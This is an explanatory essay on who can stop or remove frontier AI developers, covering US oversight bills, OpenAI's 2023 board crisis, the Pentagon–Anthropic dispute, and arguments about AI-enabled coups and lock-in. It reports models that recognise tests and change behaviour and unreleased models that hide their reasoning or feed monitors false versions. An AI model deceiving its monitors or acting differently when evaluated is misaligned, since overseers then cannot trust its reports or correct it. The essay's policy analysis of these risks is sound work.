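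Some members of Congress would rather have the government license private testers, known as independent verification organisations. The plan appeared in a June discussion draft and then in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). As introduced, the bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)).

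Under the July bill, verifiers would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the plan, argues that private verifiers are needed because the right tests don't exist yet. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that verifiers should compete and be accountable for "real-world outcomes".

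Competition would encourage verifiers to invent better tests only if they gained business by being right. Assessors chosen by the companies they assess can become too lenient, as credit rating agencies did. There are only about five frontier developers, so a verifier with two clients of equal size could lose half its income by failing one of them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

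Licensing verifiers would also give them what Partnoy calls a regulatory licence, since developers would have to hire a licensed verifier even if its tests were poor. If only three or four firms qualified, the government might hesitate to remove one, as it may have hesitated with KPMG.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which is a problem for any evaluator, public or private. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from METR, a non-profit evaluator, that testing a model's abilities before release is no longer enough. The paper adds that even a perfect test describes a model at one moment, while its uses keep changing. It calls for independent certification based on what happens after release. An evaluator would then have to keep monitoring a model and be able to withdraw its approval.

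### Three bills and the power to stop a model

Three proposals before Congress in December, none of which is law, would give the government legal power to block dangerous models. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER, by contrast, would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing and incident reporting, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill.

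| | Who tests the model | What the developer needs before release | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised version) | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards to meet | Block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verifiers | Government approval | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with government safety standards | Block the release, or issue an emergency order to halt a model |

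Refusing to approve a new model is much easier than withdrawing approval from one that people already use. Before a model's release, no customers have built their work around it, so n in the removal rule is close to zero. A year later, hospitals and banks may depend on it, and the regulator will have to weigh their losses against the danger. MONITOR's licences and SAFE's safety standards would both let the government act before release.

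SAFE's emergency orders are the clearest provision for the harder case. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", along with civil penalties and due process for developers. An emergency power is better suited to a model that has begun attacking computer systems than to a slow loss of trust, such as when a developer repeatedly reports incidents late. The EU's Article 45a similarly covers a security breach better than years of careless work.

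Blocking a model also leaves its developer in business. The company can retrain the model or submit another, just as Egan-Jones could keep rating companies after it lost its status for government bonds. This makes the power to block models easier to use, but a regulator that keeps blocking models from the same careless developer may eventually need to act against the developer itself. SAFE would partly allow this by letting CAISI limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities and require humans to oversee its research.

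Emergency powers also need a clear trigger. In November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* discussed Californian and federal proposals and warned that officials might not know what evidence justified a shutdown or whether the procedure would work. A vague trigger could make a cautious official wait too long or let a hostile one act on a pretext.

An approval that expires would avoid some of these difficulties, because the developer would have to show regularly that it still deserved approval. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate for each use of an AI system, with published thresholds, an expiry date and a public record of any suspension or revocation. The design borrows from website certificates and their public logs. It would make the terms of approval much clearer, though its scores for risk and alignment would depend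 on the same imperfect tests.

If Congress passed SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call that "a very, very long wait". Anthropic announced Mythos only eight months before the December agreement on auditors.

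## Attempts to remove trusted parties in AI

While Congress considers who should be able to stop a dangerous model, others have already tried to remove parties in AI they no longer trusted. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed to take him back four days later.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Its directors chose their own successors and could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. This structure was meant to let the directors put safety ahead of profit. Altman told Bloomberg that June that "the board can fire me" and that this was important.

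On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other two directors were Altman himself and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who quit the same day. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. It plainly had the legal right to dismiss him.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to every OpenAI employee. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it.

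An employee who resigned alone would have given up a job at the best-known company in AI. Microsoft offered jobs to all of them at once, so each risked much less by threatening to leave. Microsoft also ran the computers that OpenAI used and held a licence to its technology. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they might have been left running a company with almost no staff while he continued the same work at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing him. Late on Tuesday they agreed to his return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

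It is unclear whether Altman's conduct justified removing him. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, found that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI didn't publish the full findings. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

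The board also handled Altman's dismissal badly. It gave the staff no evidence, warned Microsoft only minutes beforehand, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to support Altman as well as loyalty to him. The board might have kept him out if it had had a successor ready and explained its decision better.

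In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The company's own board can dismiss the chief executive, and the foundation appoints the members of that board and can replace them at any time.

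The foundation can still remove OpenAI's leader, but if the company's directors disagree, it has to replace them first. When the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and Altman sat on both. The foundation's safety committee gained the power to halt the release of a model, a less drastic step than firing anyone. The staff could still threaten to leave together again under the new structure.

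### Why the Pentagon turned against Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had many more replacements to choose from when it fell out with Anthropic. It had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Claude was the first frontier model on the department's classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). It was also part of products such as Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence.

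The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic had passed an 18-month security vetting and, in July 2025, had won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and nobody at the Pentagon had treated those limits as a security risk.

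That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

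The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael worried more broadly that the department would depend on a "black box" whose maker might change how it behaved.

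Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates too much operational uncertainty for the Pentagon if it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical tool. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government, but this is a good reason to buy from someone else, because commanders can't easily plan around software that its maker might forbid them to use.

But the government did much more than change supplier. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also said no military contractor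 could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. Trump allowed the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. Browser makers phase out careless certificate authorities gradually, but they block a compromised key at once. If officials really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, it was strange to keep Claude on classified systems for six more months.

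### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and each designation went to a different court. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the second case.

| | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on suppliers to national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
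| While the case was pending | Judge blocked the designation on 26 March | Judges declined to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by 2–1, 25 September |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order.

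Much of her reasoning concerned the weakness of the government's case. Its entire rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decision. Michael warned of back doors in the memo, but Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here".

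By contrast, the D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

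The two judges in the majority had already leaned this way at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable", while Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, said she could see no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Law & Crime.

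Unpredictability is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, because it applies to every frontier model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Its remaining reason was distrust of the company, and the evidence for that came largely from Anthropic's refusal and public statements. On the other hand, if a military waits for proof of sabotage, the proof may come during a battle. Judges usually leave such decisions to officials, and in April the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

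On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former national security officials from both parties' administrations supported the request. Vincent reported that they pointed out that no other court could correct the decision, because Congress had given this court sole authority over such designations under the 2018 law.

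As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day that it probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon could move to other models before the courts settled the matter. Even Lin's March order left it free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 6 March (5 March, according to Lin), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to the D.C. Circuit opinion that Bot Mutiny describes. That put the deadline at about 2 September.

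The Pentagon narrowly missed that deadline. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish by the end of the month and said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago".

BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. It described the switch from Claude in Maven as recent, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations. According to Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026), the substitutes Sankar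 named were models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as freely downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

The removal took a little over seven months from Trump's and Hegseth's announcements on 27 February. Symantec's removal took 21 months, but it affected site owners all over the web, while the Pentagon was replacing a supplier to its own systems.

Michael said the switch had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Michael and Sankar both had reasons to call the switch painless, since Michael had pushed for the removal and Palantir sells customers the ability to swap one model for another. Neither gave measurements of how well analysts worked before and after.

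Michael admitted to reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". Even without the dispute, he said, that model might have fallen behind its competitors. The department now uses several models, which should make it easier to change suppliers again.

An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less content, and said that using Claude at home took 20 minutes for work that took four hours on government systems. This may suggest what the Pentagon was missing, but it doesn't measure the effect of the removal, because the official was comparing a private subscription with a restricted government platform. The official complained mainly that the platform could not build agents or connect to an email inbox, and changing the model would not fix either problem.

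Contractors' trade associations told Lin's court that companies had lost contracts and might have to rebuild products that contained Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried that dealing with it might hurt them.

Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. That figure is hard to check, partly because the June export controls also interrupted its sales. The government's lawyers replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen, but Lin thought her earlier order had protected the company from the worst of the damage.

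Other parts of the government kept buying from Anthropic. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) found that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered Claude in May and July, and an Energy Department official said "everybody wants" it. In April, after Hegseth had declared the company a risk, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws.

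The Pentagon could replace Claude in seven months because rivals offered models of similar quality. Mythos had fewer substitutes that spring, and reports about the National Security Agency suggest officials were more willing to overlook the label when they wanted something only Anthropic could supply. One agency's reported use doesn't prove this, but it is a reason not to assume that the government could drop a developer as easily if that developer were well ahead of its rivals.

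### OpenAI cuts off Cursor

An AI developer can also remove a customer. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among AI models from several companies. On 14 August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the end date and said it would provide no new models before then.

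According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be "confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service", because Musk's other companies had violated contracts. It did not accuse Cursor of wrongdoing. Many commentators assumed that OpenAI was using a change-of-ownership clause, but neither company confirmed this. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cut Cursor off, since Cursor now belonged to a competitor.

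Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its users' traffic. Anthropic promised the same evening to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Truell had an interest in reassuring customers, but if his figure is right, most of them would barely notice losing OpenAI's models.

Anthropic had made a similar decision in June 2025, when it sharply reduced direct access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, which OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Cursor had 11 weeks' notice, whereas Windsurf said it had less than five days' and had to find other suppliers of computing capacity at once.

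These cases reverse the usual problem of entrenchment, because a customer can lose access to a gatekeeper without doing anything wrong. A tool that relied on OpenAI for 90% of its traffic could have lost most of its business in those 11 weeks. No regulator reviews a decision to cut off a customer before it takes effect, and the customer may have no remedy beyond its contract.

### Substitutes and principles

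| | Altman at OpenAI | Anthropic at the Pentagon | Cursor and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right to remove | Clear | Clear for changing supplier; courts disagreed about the designations | Probably in the contract, though neither company named a clause |
| Alternatives | No agreed successor | Several competing models | Other models already handling about 95% of traffic |
| Time | Reversed in days | A little over seven months | 11 weeks' notice |
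| Afterwards | Altman returned and most of his opponents left the board | Anthropic kept other customers, including federal agencies | Cursor kept its other suppliers |

Of the three, OpenAI's directors had the clearest legal right to act, yet only they had to give in. Altman's supporters could take the company's staff with them, whereas the Pentagon's analysts were never going to leave for Anthropic. Staff loyalty gave much more protection against removal than a supplier got from large purchases.

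None of these cases tested whether anyone could remove a frontier developer completely. Altman lost his job for a few days, Anthropic lost one very large customer, and Cursor faced losing one supplier. Anthropic continued to train and sell models throughout its dispute with the Pentagon.

The Pentagon case also shows a danger in making gatekeepers easy to remove. The Pentagon hired Anthropic despite its restrictions, but Anthropic later lost its position over them. If Lin is right, the government punished the company for defending those restrictions in public. The former officials warned that the D.C. Circuit's ruling would let this and future administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor".

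Lin's decision suggests that a buyer can leave a supplier because it dislikes the terms, but a government that forbids other companies to deal with that supplier is using public power and should have to show a reason that would survive a hearing. The D.C. Circuit's majority might reply that the 2018 law covers only what the Pentagon and its contractors put into military systems, which is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement.

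Even a lawful change of supplier would have weakened the two limits Anthropic was defending. Hegseth told the company in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Amodei could refuse to supply Claude for autonomous weapons, but he couldn't stop the Pentagon from asking another company. Michael would say this is right, because elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military fights. In that case, any limit on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would have to come from a law that applied no matter which model the Pentagon bought.

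## Does restricted control of powerful AI become permanent?

If one AI developer were far ahead of the rest, a government that stopped trusting it would have no substitute as good as those the Pentagon found for Claude. The developer might even use its model to make itself harder to remove, which no credit bureau could do. Some researchers therefore worry that an early decision about whom to trust with AI could become permanent. Their argument has five steps:

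1. Powerful AI has dangerous abilities, so society confines the strongest models to a few trusted parties.
2. Those parties gain more from the models than outsiders can match.
3. They can turn that gain into protection against removal.
4. Whoever could remove them comes to depend on them or to share their interests.
5. The early designation may therefore become irreversible.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made most of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, July 2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most advanced models. He compared such a model to a computer, since nobody can guarantee that its users will never do harm with it. He argued that a regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model and allow access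 only to a narrow service based on it. People inside the company can still study the full model, retrain it and use it to build a better one. Howard wrote that once society starts down this path, "it's very hard to turn back. It may, indeed, be impossible."

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) asked in *AGI and lock-in* how long control through AI could last. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) asked in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a small group could use AI to seize power.

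The chance that all five steps hold is lower than the chance that any single step does. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be 17%. At 90% per step, it would be 59%.

### Do dangerous abilities keep models locked away?

The first step has partly happened, since Anthropic gave Mythos only to partners it had chosen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* supports that kind of caution. Its working group compared levels of access, from a restricted service to weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone can download. The group concluded that malicious use becomes more likely as access widens, as does the discovery of abilities the developer never expected. These conclusions are expert judgements from meetings, interviews and a survey, and the group did not measure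 actual harm.

Some opponents of restriction accept that the dangers are real. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski agrees that advanced AI could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he doesn't want a handful of private companies to decide who may work on it. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and charitable money, where scientists could study the strongest models without joining one of those companies. He thinks more researchers would catch more mistakes. But if the models were dangerous, somebody would still have to decide which researchers to admit.

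Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues for stronger defences instead. People still have to repair the software flaws that Mythos finds, and the systems for this were already overloaded. While the US government was restricting models, it proposed cutting $700 million from the agency that helps protect the country's networks. The think tank concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

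Stronger defences work better against cyberattacks than against disease. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, even if some owners are slow to install it. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and then had to reach billions of people. The Stimson Center's argument is almost entirely about cyberattacks, so it gives little reason to release a model that could help somebody design a virus.

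But a developer can often withhold dangerous abilities without withholding the whole model. In June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with filters on top. An older, weaker model answered questions on risky topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Everyone could use Fable 5 for other topics, at least until the export controls came three days later. The second step of the argument depends on insiders keeping most of a model's value to themselves, which filters on a few subjects don't let them do.

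By November some employees wanted to confine models for a different reason. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safe to release. More than two dozen sources told her that the models had been hard or impossible to control in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false version of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training them.

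This reason fits the five-step argument badly, because the argument depends on a model that is dangerous in other people's hands but obeys its owner. A company can't rely on a model it can't control to help it hold power. Even internal use may be unsafe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's most serious incidents.

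Companies also lose sales when they hold a model back. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety, which would usually mean releasing a model too soon. A company could avoid this conflict by keeping the model secret and selling products built on it, such as a drug design service, without letting outsiders use the model directly. That would be close to the narrow service Howard described.

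### How far ahead are the companies?

The leading companies' internal models are ahead of the ones they sell, which are ahead of the models anyone can download. Nobody outside the companies has a good measure of how far the internal models are ahead of those on sale. Sources told Mills that the unreleased models were "far more powerful", and the public has seen some of their work. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

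For the second gap, the Stimson Center cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who estimated that open models were six to nine months behind the frontier. It therefore expected an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year. Kimi K3 matched Fable on at least one benchmark that summer, which is consistent with that forecast but isn't enough to confirm it.

Even if a developer stays the same number of months behind the leader, the difference in their abilities can grow. Suppose ability on some measure doubles every six months. A developer nine months behind then has about 35% of the leader's ability. If progress speeds up and ability doubles every two months, the same lag leaves the developer with less than 5%.

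The lag might also grow if companies stopped releasing their best models. Developers can train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, but only if they have access to the stronger model. Anthropic tried to prevent distillation with Fable. Its filter at first gave suspected distillers a weaker model's answers without telling them. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Konwinski thought the larger problem was that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its own to make. The filter made it harder to copy dangerous abilities, but it also protected Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose mattered more.

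Rising costs make it harder to catch up independently. In 2023 Howard thought a company could train a leading model for about $100 million, which even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest public companies could afford. Konwinski now puts the full cost in the billions.

Even an outsider with a perfect copy of a model might get less out of it. James Tillman of the research group Forethought explained why in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026). Many models do better on a task when they can use more computing power, for example by reasoning for longer. Early reasoning models stopped improving at about the largest amount of computing power they had used on a single task in training. Some newer models keep improving well beyond that amount, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

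He measures it by comparing the improvement with the earlier trend. Suppose a model gained 10 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, up to the training limit. At 1,000 times that limit, continuing the trend would add another 30 points. If the model gains only 15, its extrapolation slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 would mean it gained all 30, and a slope of 0 would mean it gained nothing.

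Under these conditions, a company with a thousand times more computing power than a university can do things with the same model that the university can't. Tillman also expects testing for dangerous abilities to become much harder. An evaluator with a modest budget could find a model harmless even though its owner could make it dangerous by spending more.

Still, a more capable model does not immediately give its owner more power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, using it in products, and the slow process by which organisations change how they work. It finds that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can endanger people. A hospital, for example, won't let a better model treat patients as soon as it is released. But a developer can use a new model in its own research at once, because it doesn't have to wait for other organisations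 to adopt it. Slow adoption therefore limits a developer's control over the economy more than it limits a growing lead in AI itself.

### Rulers who need fewer people

A ruler who gives an illegal order needs people to carry it out. When Wolfgang Kapp and rebel soldiers seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank refused him money and workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow could not get an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament.

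Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and technical staff, removing the restraint that comes from needing their cooperation. A head of government could have AI systems built to obey only that person. An executive could secretly train a model to serve the company's leaders and then sell it to the army. Or a small group could keep to itself abilities such as designing new weapons or breaking into military networks.

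Suppose a ruler needs 20 commanders to obey an illegal order, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. If machines that always obey replace 18 of them, the ruler needs just two people to obey, and the chance rises to 81%.

AI could also strengthen the restraint, because thousands of copies of one model tend to make the same decision. If the developer had trained the model to reliably refuse illegal orders, the whole force would refuse together. Much would then depend on who trained the model and whether anyone else could check it.

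In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Sam Altman back by threatening to leave. If a company's models did most of its work, it would have less to fear from a walkout, and power would move from staff to whoever controlled the models. That would have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, but it would also help a chief executive who wanted to do something dangerous over the staff's objections.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone plotting against them. States and companies have treated people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes cheaper and better at one job after another, companies that keep their human staff will lose business to those that don't, and the winners will have more money to lobby for rules that suit them. Eventually the state may collect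 most of its taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to have little reason to give its citizens a voice. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about governments that rely on oil revenue.

Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, so oil wealth doesn't always undermine democracy. But Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and people might have less time to strengthen theirs before AI replaces much of their work.

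Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes a bad outcome, closer to Orwell's *1984*, in which the state uses AI to watch for dissent. Easier fact-checking helps voters decide whom to remove, but it doesn't give them a way to remove a leader who no longer needs their votes, taxes or labour.

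Hadshar worries that existing checks are too slow. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said that checks and balances had evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that people with vast AI workforces might bypass them. Elections could continue while a few people decided everything important. Courts could also be too slow during a rapid change in AI. Their main rulings on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic took about six months in California and seven in Washington, although a judge blocked one designation within weeks.

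### Would a government stop a company?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future.

The figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in almost every field, arrives this century. It also assumes that people have solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If the first assumption has an 80% chance of being true, and the second has a 60% chance given the first, the estimate falls to about 11%. Failure to solve alignment would bring other dangers, including AI systems that nobody controls.

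Almost all of the estimate is personal judgement. The author combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can reveal inconsistencies, but it can't make the inputs more reliable. The author gives wide ranges, and the ranking of the dangers is more useful than the number.

Routes that involve only a company's leaders add up to about 8%. Nonplus keeps this figure low mainly because a government can notice when one of its own companies is gaining too much power and stop it. Events in 2026 support this. The Commerce Department used export controls to get Anthropic to take two models offline, and Anthropic could only negotiate and complain.

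But a government can only stop what it knows about. Howard warned in 2023 that companies with the full models would know more than the governments trying to regulate them. The American review system begins when a company plans a wider release, so a company that used a powerful model only internally might never trigger it. Qureshi described one version of this danger in the interview published by 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice on major global problems. In this scenario, a single company's AI keeps improving itself and quickly becomes far better than any other, and the company's executives come to dominate the United States and then the world.

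Most of the danger involves a head of government, by nonplus's estimates. The most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. In the second case, the government can remove the company but doesn't want to, because its leader benefits from the arrangement. Government power, which keeps the estimate for company-only routes at 8%, makes this route more dangerous.

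An autocracy could take the first route by developing its own AI, without anyone else designating it a trusted gatekeeper, so the 23% isn't an estimate of how likely the five-step argument is to be right. This route also gives democratic governments a reason to hesitate before restricting their own companies, since a rival state might catch up while those companies are held back.

So far there is only weak evidence that the American government shares the companies' interests. Görgen wrote that the "morally binding" agreement Trump signed in September had turned the companies' self-regulation into state policy. But the same administration had taken Anthropic's best models off the market and was fighting the company in court. There is clearer evidence that the government depends on the companies. The National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos while its parent department was calling Anthropic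 a security risk.

People in other countries have even less control, because they can't vote for the American officials who might restrain these companies. The Stimson Center pointed out that the export controls showed foreign governments how easily Washington could cut them off from American AI. It expects some of those governments to turn to Chinese models. That would leave them dependent on another foreign power, but having two suppliers would make it harder for either to impose its terms.

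### How long could control last?

Irreversible control goes further than entrenchment because nobody could end it at all. The essay *What is lock-in?* collects definitions of this condition, including one in which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably last a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's stricter definition requires a single highest decision-maker, run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose values don't change. AGI is usually taken to mean AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can.

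Past dictatorships ended when rulers died, successors wanted something else, subjects rebelled or foreign armies invaded. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could prevent all of these. An AI system doesn't grow old, and its keepers can store exact copies of its goals in many places and compare them for errors. AI systems could also carry out those goals, so the regime wouldn't depend on the loyalty of each new generation of officials.

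Comparing copies can make a stored record much more reliable. If a single copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted each year, it has a 63% chance of being corrupted at least once in 1,000 years. With three copies, each with the same independent risk, the system can check them every year and restore any copy that disagrees with the other two. The record then fails only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, which has about a 0.3% chance of happening over 1,000 years.

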